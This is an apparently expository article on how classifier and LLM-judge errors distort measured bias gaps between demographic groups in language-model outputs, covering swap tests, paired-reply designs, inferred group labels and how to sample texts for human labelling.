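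*RealToxicityPrompts* also reports the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The highest score is more likely to come from a text that the classifier overrates. Suppose every text deserves a score of 0.3 and the classifier's scores are normally distributed around that value. The expected maximum is about 0.50 if the standard deviation is 0.10, and about 0.59 if it is 0.15. A classifier that is noisier on texts about one group will therefore make that group's worst case look worse, even if its average score is right for both groups.

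### The largest gap among many groups

A study of twenty groups has 190 pairs of groups to compare, so researchers often report only the highest rate minus the lowest. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that random noise in each group's measured rate inflates such summaries. Noise tends to have raised the highest measured rate and lowered the lowest, so the gap between them widens even when all groups have the same true rate.

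For the variance between groups, they derive the exact excess. If group $k$'s figure has standard error $\sigma_k$ and there are $K$ groups, the expected variance of the measured figures is the true variance plus

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

Subtracting this term removes the excess. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues study a predictive model's performance for each group, but their argument holds for any noisy number computed per group, so it also applies to measured rates of harmful text.

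Group-dependent classifier errors have a similar effect, but generating more texts doesn't reduce it. Suppose 4% of the texts about each of 20 groups are harmful, the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80, and its specificity varies across groups with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With unlimited texts, the expected largest gap is about 3.6 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero. Under the same assumptions, it would be 1.1 points for two groups and 4.8 for a hundred. For 20 groups, sampling error alone would produce a largest gap of about 4.5 points with 500 texts per group and under half a point with 50,000. The correction for sampling error doesn't remove the part of the gap that comes from the classifier.

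The group at the top of such a ranking may be the one whose texts the classifier most often flags by mistake. But the largest measured gap is not necessarily larger than the largest true gap. Error rates that are equal across groups shrink every gap by the factor J, and random differences in error rates then raise the largest gap from that smaller value. A classifier that misses the most harm in texts about the worst-treated group could shrink it further.

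### Mean scores and cut-offs

When a classifier returns a score, raising the cut-off for a flag reduces false positives and increases misses. If the scores of harmless texts are distributed differently in the two groups, moving the cut-off can also change the size or direction of the gap between the groups.

In the following invented example, 10% of the texts about group A and 4% of those about group B are again harmful, so the true gap is 6 points. The classifier scores harmful texts about both groups equally well, but it often gives a harmless text a mid-range score just because the text mentions group B.

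| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate, A / B | Measured rates, A / B | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 12% / 25% | 20.3% / 27.8% | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5% / 8% | 12.5% / 10.9% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1% / 1% | 5.9% / 3.0% | 2.9 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, group B appears to fare worse. At 0.8, the gap is in the right direction and the false positive rates are equal, but the classifier misses half of the harmful texts and the gap is about half its true size. If a researcher reports only one of these cut-offs, the choice of cut-off affects the result more than the number of texts does. Reporting several cut-offs shows whether the direction depends on that choice, although a direction that stays the same could still be wrong.

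Averaging the scores removes the need to choose a cut-off, but classifier errors still affect the result. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the share of texts above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The gap in mean scores is therefore the average of the gaps at all these cut-offs, including low ones where false positives dominate.

The formula for the measured rate also applies to mean scores. If harmless texts have a mean score of $c_0$ and harmful ones a mean score of $c_1$, a group's mean is $c_0 + (c_1 - c_0)\,p$. With $c_0 = 0.10$ and $c_1 = 0.80$ for both groups, the means are 0.170 and 0.128, and the gap of 0.042 has the right sign. If the harmless texts about group B average 0.15 instead, group B's mean rises to 0.176 and the gap reverses, even if the shift moves no text across a cut-off of 0.5.

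Features unrelated to harm can cause such shifts. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports mean Perspective scores over 25 continuations. Its developers noticed that the score seemed to rise with text length, so they scored only the first complete sentence. If a model writes more about one group, an average over full texts could show a gap that comes partly from length. Empty continuations lower the average under *GLaM*'s rule, which scores them as zero, so a model that returns them more often for one group would appear less harmful toward that group.

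### Two replies to the same request

In a paired design, the model answers the same request twice, with only the group changed. If a classifier scores each reply separately, errors that the request triggers affect both replies and tend to cancel in the difference between the groups' scores. For example, a cooking question and a legal question may produce different numbers of false positives, but each group gets both questions.

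Eloundou and colleagues measured stereotyping in ChatGPT with such pairs, changing only the stored user name. GPT-4o read the request and both replies without the names and chose one of three answers: giving Reply 1 to a woman and Reply 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the opposite assignment would be, or neither would. A pair counts as forward if the assignment GPT-4o called harmful is the one that occurred, and as reverse if the opposite assignment occurred. The net score is the forward rate minus the reverse rate.

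GPT-4o also strongly favored one of the first two answers, regardless of which reply came first. The researchers therefore submitted each pair in both orders and kept the smaller of the two probabilities for each judgement. For example, if GPT-4o gave the forward answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, they used 0.3, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one.

Subtracting the reverse rate cancels many kinds of judge error. Suppose the chatbot ignores the name, so its replies differ only by chance. Each reply in a pair was then equally likely to go to either group, and a judge that can't see the names will give forward and reverse verdicts equally often. The expected net score is therefore zero, however inaccurate the judge is. This isn't guaranteed for an ordinary gap between two measured rates.

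The protection ends when the name changes the reply in a harmless way. Let $F$, $R$ and $N$ be the shares of pairs that human raters would call forward, reverse and neither. Let $s$ be the judge's chance of recognising a stereotype in the right direction and $w$ its chance of reversing it, and assume that both are the same for forward and reverse pairs. If the judge calls a neutral pair forward with probability $u_F$ and reverse with probability $u_R$, then

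$$\text{measured net score} = (s - w)(F - R) + (u_F - u_R)\,N.$$

The first term is the true net score, reduced by misses and reversals. The second is zero if wrong verdicts on neutral pairs are equally common in both directions, but not if the judge mistakes harmless differences for stereotypes when those differences vary with the name. Because nearly all pairs are neutral, the second term can easily be larger than the first. The net gender scores on random chats were below 0.1%, so one extra wrong forward verdict per 1,000 pairs would be enough to produce a score of that size.

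One published disagreement is a clear candidate for such a mistake. A user asked for a short biography of someone who loves reading. The reply to Kimberly used "her" for the reader and the reply to James used "he", with otherwise similar praise. GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means certainty of a forward stereotype, while human raters averaged 0.10. The researchers had removed names from the replies because GPT-4o tended to rate any reply with a visible name as a stereotype, but the pronouns still revealed which reply went to which group.

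For each of the four comparisons, Eloundou and colleagues list the three pairs on which the judge and the raters differed most. In all twelve, GPT-4o's rating was at least 0.67 and the human average was within 0.24 of zero. In the three Hispanic–White examples, the human average was negative. In one of them, the user asked in badly misspelt English how well the chatbot understood. The reply to Anne pointed out the spelling errors, while the reply to Marisela said that the chatbot understood perfectly. GPT-4o rated this pair 0.96, but the human average was −0.23, so more raters saw harm in swapping the two replies. These twelve pairs are the worst cases, so they can't give an error rate, but they suggest that the judge was overconfident rather than missing stereotypes.

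GPT-4o's agreement with people also depended on the type of bias. Its ratings correlated less with human ratings for race than for gender, and it agreed with people on the direction of the stereotype in 90% of gender pairs, 74% of Black–White pairs, 68% of Asian–White pairs and 42% of Hispanic–White pairs. Direction means little for pairs rated near zero, and each comparison used only about 50 pairs, with 40 raters per pair. The researchers also chose pairs from across the range of GPT-4o's ratings, so extreme cases were far more common than in ordinary chats. Still, they warn that the finding of more gender bias than racial bias in most domains may partly reflect how GPT-4o rates each type.

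Across 66 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its forward rate. If the judge's verdicts had come mainly from chance differences, the two rates would have been similar, so most verdicts evidently came from something that varied with the name. This is good evidence that the replies differed by gender, but weaker evidence that the difference was harmful, since pronouns in a biography would produce the same pattern.

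Errors that cancel on average still add noise to the score. The chatbot sometimes refused a request under one name and answered it under the other by chance, and GPT-4o tended to call such pairs harmful. If 1% of replies are refusals, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one. If the judge flagged all of those pairs, it would take roughly 80,000 pairs for a net score of 0.1% to be two standard errors from zero. Eloundou and colleagues removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately. Removing refusals makes the score more precise, but readers then need both results, because only the refusal rates would show whether the model refused one group more often.

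### When a classifier also assigns the group

In the designs above, the researcher sets the group by writing it into the prompt or choosing the name. Studies of real users often have to infer the group, and errors in that inference shrink the gap further, in addition to the effect of the bias classifier's errors. Suppose 20% of the texts labelled as group A really belong to group B, and 10% of those labelled B really belong to A. If these errors are unrelated to harm, the 6-point gap falls to 4.2 points even with a perfect bias classifier.

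Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested how such mistakes affect real estimates. They used several tools to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, and in some cases their addresses, and compared the results with the race each voter had reported. The outcomes were party registration and age instead of harmful text, but the problem is the same. Among voters with a party record, 20.4% of White and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When the researchers treated the race that each tool rated most likely as correct, every tool understated the gap, by 36% to 65%.

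Missing labels caused a different error. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure for any tool, but it labelled only half of all the voters. It often answered "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. About 4.4 of those 6.0 years came from which voters Haiku labelled, so they would have remained even if all its labels had been correct.

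Using a second tool to label the voters that Haiku skips can reduce the error in one score and increase it in another. Pipal and colleagues did this with pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files. The share of all voters with a correct label rose from 45% to 78%, and the error in the age gap nearly vanished, but the error in the registration gap grew. Haiku alone understated the registration gap by 19.1 points and the combination understated it by 26.2. The combination had the larger error in all 500 resamples of the data. The skipped names were harder to label, and pyethnicity got only 67% of them right, compared with 90% of the names that Haiku had labelled, so adding the missing voters also added many wrong labels.

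More accurate predictions for individuals did not guarantee a more accurate estimate of the gap between groups, even with an estimator designed for group differences. BISG, a standard method, uses surnames and addresses to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. BIRDiE, a statistical model, combines those probabilities with the outcome to estimate the gap. With tract-level addresses, its estimate of the registration gap was off by 2.0 points. Adding the LLMs' answers raised how often the most likely race was correct from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but the estimate of the gap was then off by 3.4 to 5.4 points. This increase was within sampling error, so the LLMs' answers did not demonstrably improve the estimate or make it worse.

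In an exploratory check, Pipal and colleagues recalibrated the BISG probabilities on voters of known race, which raised accuracy to 77.4% but also increased the error in the registration gap from 2.0 to 10.3 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers raised accuracy to 81.4% and reduced the error to 6.2 points, still significantly more than the original error. The LLM therefore didn't cause the increase in error in this check, but the most accurate predictions still gave a worse estimate than the least accurate ones. These error sizes come from one state and two outcomes and may not hold for chatbot users.

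Researchers can instead use probabilities as weights, so that a person with a 60% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.6 of a member. In the voter data, this method still understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the bias of such weighted estimates for a broad class of measures, including false positive and false negative rates. It expresses the bias in terms of two quantities that a researcher can vary over plausible values to get a range for the gap when the true groups are unknown.

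## Testing whether a classifier errs more on texts about some groups

If a classifier's error rates are the same for two groups, its errors shrink the measured gap between them but keep its direction. If the rates differ, the errors can create a gap or reverse it. Researchers can look for such differences before anyone labels the model's output by hand. The usual test changes only the group named in a sentence and checks whether the classifier's label changes. This test clearly reveals some causes of group-dependent errors but completely misses others.

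### Why error rates differ between groups

Toxicity models are trained on comments that people have labelled, and they can learn to treat an identity word as a sign of toxicity if it often appears in toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in an early toxicity model at Jigsaw, which gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in the team's test data, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The training data had too few harmless uses for the model to learn that the word alone doesn't make a comment toxic. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles reduced the bias, and the model performed about as well overall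 as before.

Dialect can have the same effect even when a text contains no identity word. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on tweets that crowd workers had rated. It wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. But its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), because the raters had called most of them offensive and the classifier rarely missed an offensive tweet.

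The raters' labels were part of the problem. When workers judged whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, their average answer was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, add that much real toxicity targets minorities. Words for minorities would therefore be over-represented in toxic comments even if every label were right.

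LLM judges still label texts differently depending on dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English and had 19 LLMs label them. Eighteen of the 19 labeled the African American versions toxic more often, and the average difference was 9.1 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 20 messages are few and running a model 50 times on the same ones doesn't add variety, but its direction is hard to dispute. Changing only a first name in a short biography had much smaller effects. Black names raised the share of "aggressive" labels by 1.2 points on average, and the change was statistically significant for only one model. Dialect will therefore distort a bias score mainly when the language model under study uses it more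 often in texts about one group, for example in dialogue.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify, because the same word can be an insult or a term of affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLM-based systems and Perspective on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the communities concerned. Agreement between the systems and the majority label, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was below zero for nearly every system. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), whose raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group. A language model belongs to no group, so a study of generated text needs its own rule about who to treat as the speaker.

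Error rates can also differ because texts about different groups contain different kinds of harm, such as slurs or condescending remarks. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services. One of them, Perspective, missed 75.4% of the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate, but only 20.9% of those in Civil Comments, where the hate is explicit. It would therefore miss a larger share of the harm in texts about a group if that harm is mostly implicit. Error rates can differ on harmless texts too. If a language model often describes discrimination when it writes about one group, it will quote more hateful phrases to condemn them, and classifiers often flag such quotations.

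Sometimes the harmful content isn't aimed at the group in the prompt. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 continued a prompt about "the ladies" with an insult to a man. Detoxify scored the text 0.88 for toxicity, and a bias study would have counted it toward the toxicity rate for women. In another example, a bride is raped. If such continuations are more common for one group, they raise that group's measured rate even though the texts don't demean it.

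Finally, a classifier may apply its definition of harm more strictly to some groups than to others, even when the wording is otherwise identical. The most direct test for this is to swap the group named in a fixed sentence, which also shows whether the classifier has learned to react to identity words themselves.

### How the identity-swap test works

The test needs sentences in which the group can change while everything else, including the correct label, stays the same.

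1. Write templates with a blank for the group, such as "I have so much disdain for these ___". Include harmful and harmless ones.
2. Fill each blank with every group, and have people confirm that all versions of a template deserve the same label.
3. Run the classifier on every version with the same instructions and settings.
4. For each template, subtract the other groups' average error from the error of the group in question.
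5. Average these differences separately over the harmful templates (for misses) and the harmless ones (for false positives).
6. Resample the templates to get an interval.

Dixon and colleagues already used templates of this kind and compared error rates for each identity word. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, turn the comparison into a figure for each group. Let $x_{tg}$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{x}_{t,-g}$ be the average of these values over the other groups. With $n$ templates, the *excess error* of group $g$ is

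$$\text{excess}_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(x_{tg} - \bar{x}_{t,-g}\right).$$

Suppose there are seven groups. A harmful template that the classifier misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. One that it misses for all seven groups adds 0, so sentences that are hard to classify whatever the group don't raise any group's sum. One that it misses only for Muslims adds −1/6 to the sum for women. The excess errors of all the groups add up to zero, so a large excess for one group pushes the other figures slightly below zero. A small negative figure therefore doesn't show that the classifier treats that group differently.

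A program draws as many templates as there are in the set, with replacement, and recomputes the excess error. Wang and Song repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The program has to draw whole templates rather than single sentences because the classifier tends to get all seven versions of a sentence right or all seven wrong.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. "They should go back where they came from" attacks immigrants but makes little sense about women. Hartmann and colleagues avoided the problem by using only neutral sentence pairs, 34 in all, because they judged harmful pairs too demanding to construct. Their pairs can test for false positives but not for misses. *HateCheck*, the set of test sentences that Wang and Song used, contains both neutral and harmful sentences. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had five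 trained annotators label every sentence. When fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template.

### Hateful statements about women

Wang and Song used the 421 *HateCheck* templates that exist for all seven of the benchmark's groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026, they ran four commercial LLMs suited to labelling large numbers of texts. All four would pass as good classifiers by the usual standards, since each had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95 on the full benchmark, which corresponds to a Youden's J above 0.90.

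| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the label depends on the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

The least accurate classifier had the most even error rates across groups. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. If all of them came from the shared templates, its false negative rate was 9.8% for women and about 1.5% for the other groups. Hy4 also had an excess miss rate of 2.9 points for immigrants. No other group had a clear excess with any of the four classifiers.

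With seven groups, four classifiers and two kinds of error, there are 56 intervals, and about three of them would exclude zero by chance. Hy4's and DeepSeek's results for women are too far from zero to be explained by chance. They also match an older finding by Röttger and colleagues, who tested a BERT model, a smaller kind of language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. It got 65% of the identity sentences about women wrong, roughly twice the share for any other group.

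The classifiers also produced a short reason for each label, and Wang and Song compared the reasons within each template. Hy4's reason for "I have so much disdain for these women" described it as personal dislike, but its reason for the same sentence about trans people described it as hate speech against a protected group. Wang and Song searched the reasons for wording that denied an attack on a group or described the text as personal, and for wording that mentioned protected status. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women but got them right for other groups. In 22 of these, its reasons contained the first kind of wording for women and the second kind for at least one other group. The same was true of DeepSeek's reasons in 9 of 16 such templates.

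This is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because any classifier that answers "not hateful" has to give a reason, and denying that the text attacks a group is the obvious one. The instructions also listed the label before the reason, so the classifiers may have written the reason to fit a label they had already given. The finding of excess misses doesn't depend on these reasons. The reasons mainly suggest examining how the classifiers separate attacks on a person from attacks on a group.

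Ambiguous wording can explain at most part of the excess misses. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat against "that woman" may therefore be less clearly about her group, and the correct label may not be quite the same for both versions. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about women as a group, and nine of its misses were hateful sentences with altered spelling.

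A clearer definition of hate speech didn't solve the problem. Wang and Song added the benchmark's own definition to the instructions, including its list of protected characteristics, which names sex. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but the intervals include a drop of about four points, so the definition may have helped somewhat. Adding it raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The list includes national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

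Chance and Chang got a similar result with reclaimed slurs. When they instructed ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model became more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

### Why the false positives still matter

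The false positive rates also differed between groups before Wang and Song controlled for the sentence. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, its false positive rate was 3.6 points higher for Black people (0.2 to 7.8), and most of the other false positive gaps nearly disappeared. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some of the groups. Wang and Song conclude that such gaps come mostly from the benchmark's composition.

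The conclusion is right about the cause, but a bias score can still be wrong. A group's signed error depends on all the false positives among its texts, whatever produces them. If a language model writes reclaimed slurs in texts about Black people but not in texts about immigrants, the classifier's errors on those slurs distort the gap just as much as a bias against the word "Black" would. The swap test removes these differences by design, so a classifier can pass it and still distort the score. In Röttger and colleagues' test, Perspective's accuracy on the identity templates was similar for all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%. Yet it flagged all 19 harmless sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word and only 4 of 15 with a reclaimed form of the b-word.

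GLM's excess of false positives would also change the measured gap between groups more than Hy4's larger excess of misses, because harmless texts usually outnumber harmful ones. If 10% of the texts about women are hateful, Hy4's 8.3 points of excess misses lower women's measured rate by 0.8 points relative to the other groups. If 0.5% are hateful, they lower it by 0.04 points. GLM's 3.6-point excess of false positives for Black people would raise their measured rate by 3.2 points if 10% of the texts about them were hateful, and by 3.6 points if 0.5% were.

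The test is least precise on harmless templates, where precision matters most, because there are only 96 of them. DeepSeek's labels for women matched those for the other groups on all 96, so resampling gives an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. That interval is far too narrow, because resampling can't produce a difference that never occurred in the data. A common rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives an upper limit of about 3% for the share of harmless templates on which the labels could differ. A 3-point difference in false positive rates is larger than many published gaps. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless templates with no differences.

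People wrote these test sentences, which average about nine words and are mostly blunt. Texts generated by language models are usually longer and contain far more borderline content, so the excess errors found on the test sentences can't simply go into the gap formula. Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on their test show only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A study has to estimate its error rates from reference labels on its own outputs. Wang and Song's four classifiers all come from Chinese developers, and other models may behave differently. Model size may also matter, since Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that larger LLMs were less likely to change their hate label when cues to the speaker's ethnicity in a text changed.

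### A shift in scores is not an error rate

Many swap tests report a classifier's average scores instead of its mistakes. In *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024) took sentences from a dataset of stereotypes and put a phrase naming a group in front of each, as in "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic". They scored the results with four tools that bias studies use. Detoxify's mean toxicity was 0.267 when the sentences began with "Blacks", 0.096 with "Whites" and 0.098 with "Asians". The regard classifier's mean negative score was 0.673 for "Atheists" and 0.510 for "Christians". VADER gave the same mean, 0.079, for all three racial groups.

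Since only the first word changed, the word "Blacks" clearly affects Detoxify's scores, but the mean scores don't show how many labels would change. Suppose a study flags texts that score 0.5 or more. If every sentence scored close to its group's mean, Detoxify would flag none of them, and the shift would have no effect on the measured rates. With the same two means, about 53% of the "Blacks" sentences could instead score exactly 0.5 and the rest 0, while every "Whites" sentence stayed below the cut-off. The flag rate would then be about 53 points higher for "Blacks". It could even be 19 points lower, if 19% of the "Whites" sentences scored 0.5 and the rest 0, while no "Blacks" sentence reached the cut-off. To find the actual difference, a researcher has to count the labels at the study's cut-off.

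Even the number of changed labels wouldn't be an error rate, because Demchak and colleagues had no reference labels for toxicity. A higher score may produce a false positive on a harmless sentence or prevent a false negative on a harmful one. Some readers would find the plural "Blacks" disrespectful in itself, and by their judgment part of the increase would be correct. The groups in these sentences hold the opinion and are not its target, so the results may not apply to texts that describe the groups.

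A shift like Detoxify's matters more in a study that reports mean scores instead of flags, because it would directly change the measured gap between groups. VADER passed the swap test, but passing can mean little. Its word list evidently gives the names of the racial groups no weight, so swapping them doesn't change its scores. Dhamala and colleagues' raters found that VADER missed about half of the negative texts, and a swap test can't rule out that it misses more of them for one group.

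### Disagreement between two tools

If two tools disagree about which group fares worse, the disagreement can reveal a problem without any reference labels. When both tools measure the same property, and each has equal error rates across groups and a J above zero, both preserve the sign of the true gap. They must then agree on which group fares worse, apart from sampling error.

Akyürek and colleagues found several cases in which the choice of classifier changed whether texts generated from female or male prompts scored higher. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 complete the BOLD prompts and divided the mean score for female prompts by the mean for male prompts. On GPT-2's texts, the ratio for positive sentiment was 1.03 with VADER and 0.94 with a DistilBERT model. On GPT-3's texts, the ratio for toxicity was 1.83 with Detoxify and 0.85 with Perspective.

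The sentiment result is weak evidence because both ratios are close to 1 and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The paper also describes the DistilBERT model as tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, which is an odd basis for a sentiment tool. The toxicity result is stronger. Akyürek and colleagues repeated the comparison with four combinations of text length and randomness, and Detoxify's ratio was always at least 1.60 while Perspective's was always 0.85 or lower. Either at least one tool's errors depended on the group, or the tools were measuring different things. With another set of prompts, built from simple templates, both tools gave ratios above 1 throughout. This agreement is less informative than the disagreement, since both tools could be making the same mistake.

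The column for human ratings is empty, so the study can't show which tool was wrong. The models and tools are old, but the same argument applies to two LLM judges.

### Error or a different property

Bias scores can disagree without any classifier error, because toxicity, sentiment and regard are different properties, and a language model's texts can differ between groups in one but not another. When Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10, the female-to-male ratio for toxicity rose from 1.07 to 1.43 while the ratio for sentiment hardly changed, and both results could be correct.

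The same ambiguity arises between a classifier and its reference labels. All four of Wang and Song's classifiers mislabelled the same 26 *HateCheck* sentences, about ten times as many as would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Twenty-four of these, such as "You are human garbage," abused individuals or groups that the benchmark doesn't treat as protected. The benchmark therefore labels them non-hateful, but the classifiers evidently count any severe abuse as hate. Similarly, Hy4's new misses for immigrants are errors by the benchmark's labels, but they follow from a literal reading of the definition in the instructions.

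A researcher can distinguish classifier errors from a difference in definition by defining the property before looking at any labels, including whom the harm has to target, and having people apply that definition to the disputed texts. If their labels differ from the classifier's, the classifier has made an error under that definition. If the classifier's labels consistently fit another definition, it is measuring a different property, which can also change the measured gap between groups. Suppose a language model's texts insult individual men more often than individual women, but demean women as a group more often than men. Even if two classifiers each applied their own definition correctly, one that flags every insult could show men faring worse, while one that flags only attacks on groups would show women faring worse.

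## Labelling a sample of texts to measure the errors

Swap tests and disagreements between tools can suggest that a classifier errs more often on texts about some groups, but they can't show how much its errors change a particular gap. To find out, people have to label some of the texts the study scored. When harmful texts are rare, a few hundred labels per group are usually enough to estimate the classifier's false positive rate but too few to estimate its sensitivity.

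### How to draw and label the sample

1. Write down the definition of the property before anyone looks at the scores.
2. Fix the classifier's version, instructions and cut-off. Use other texts to tune them.
3. Draw texts at random within each group from the outputs that the study scored.
4. Mix the groups together and hide the classifier's labels. Hide the group too, if raters can still apply the definition without knowing it.
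5. Have at least two raters label every text independently, and settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
6. Publish each group's true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, along with the raters' agreement.

The sample has to come from the study's own outputs because a classifier's error rates depend on the texts it labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges' verdicts with reference labels on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest agreement on one benchmark and the second-lowest on another. Those judges were choosing the better of two replies, but a bias classifier's published accuracy may transfer just as badly to the study's outputs.

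The classifier should also be tuned on texts outside the labelled sample, because a classifier tuned on that sample will look more accurate there than it is on the remaining texts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting an LLM judge's instructions after looking over a few disagreements counts as tuning. If the study uses the same prompts for every group, the researcher should sample prompts rather than individual texts and have raters label every group's text for each sampled prompt.

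Raters who see the classifier's label tend to adopt it. *The LLM Effect* (2024) had expert annotators label transcripts with and without an LLM's suggestions. Their agreement with the LLM averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed similar anchoring among crowd workers and left open whether specialists would resist it better, but the experts in *The LLM Effect* did not. A researcher who shows raters the classifier's labels will therefore undercount its errors.

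Hiding the group from raters is harder. Replacing "the woman" with "the person" stops them from applying a stricter standard to one group, but they may need to know the group to recognise a stereotype. Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers rated tweets in African American English as less offensive when the instructions mentioned the dialect. Raters have to see the group if the definition they are applying depends on it.

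A single agreement figure can't replace the four counts. On MT-Bench, one of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks, 85% raw agreement is only about 0.48 after correction for chance. Even with a corrected agreement of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", about 37% of tests in Arawjo's simulations of biased judges showed a significant difference between equal conditions, instead of the intended 5%.

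### Random and enriched samples

In a random sample, every text about a group has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rates directly estimate the error rates on all of that group's texts. But the sample contains few harmful texts when harm is rare. The following table assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The last two columns give the number of labelled texts per group that a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups.

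| True rate | Harmful texts in a random 500 | 95% margin, sensitivity (points) | 95% margin, false positive rate (points) | Texts to detect sensitivities of 80% and 70% | Texts to detect false positive rates of 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | ±11 | ±2 | 2,900 | 480 |
| 4% | 20 | ±18 | ±2 | 7,300 | 450 |
| 0.5% | 2 or 3 | no useful estimate | ±2 | 58,000 | 430 |

When harm is rare, a random sample estimates the false positive rate more precisely than the sensitivity. The false positive rate is also the error rate that matters most for the gap, but a study that reports a ratio needs a good estimate of the sensitivity too.

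Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. These numbers are meant for correcting an average score and are far too low for measuring a classifier's sensitivity to rare harm. If 4% of the texts are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains 1.2 harmful texts on average, and 29% of such samples contain none.

Many researchers therefore oversample texts that the classifier flagged. This changes the apparent error rates, and can do so by different amounts for different groups. In the equal-error example, with sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 and true rates of 10% for A and 4% for B, suppose there are 10,000 texts per group. The classifier flags 1,250 texts about A and 800 about B. If a researcher draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged texts from each group and computes specificity from the raw counts, the result is about 73% for A and 62% for B.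 The true specificity is 95% for both groups, so the difference between them comes from the sampling.

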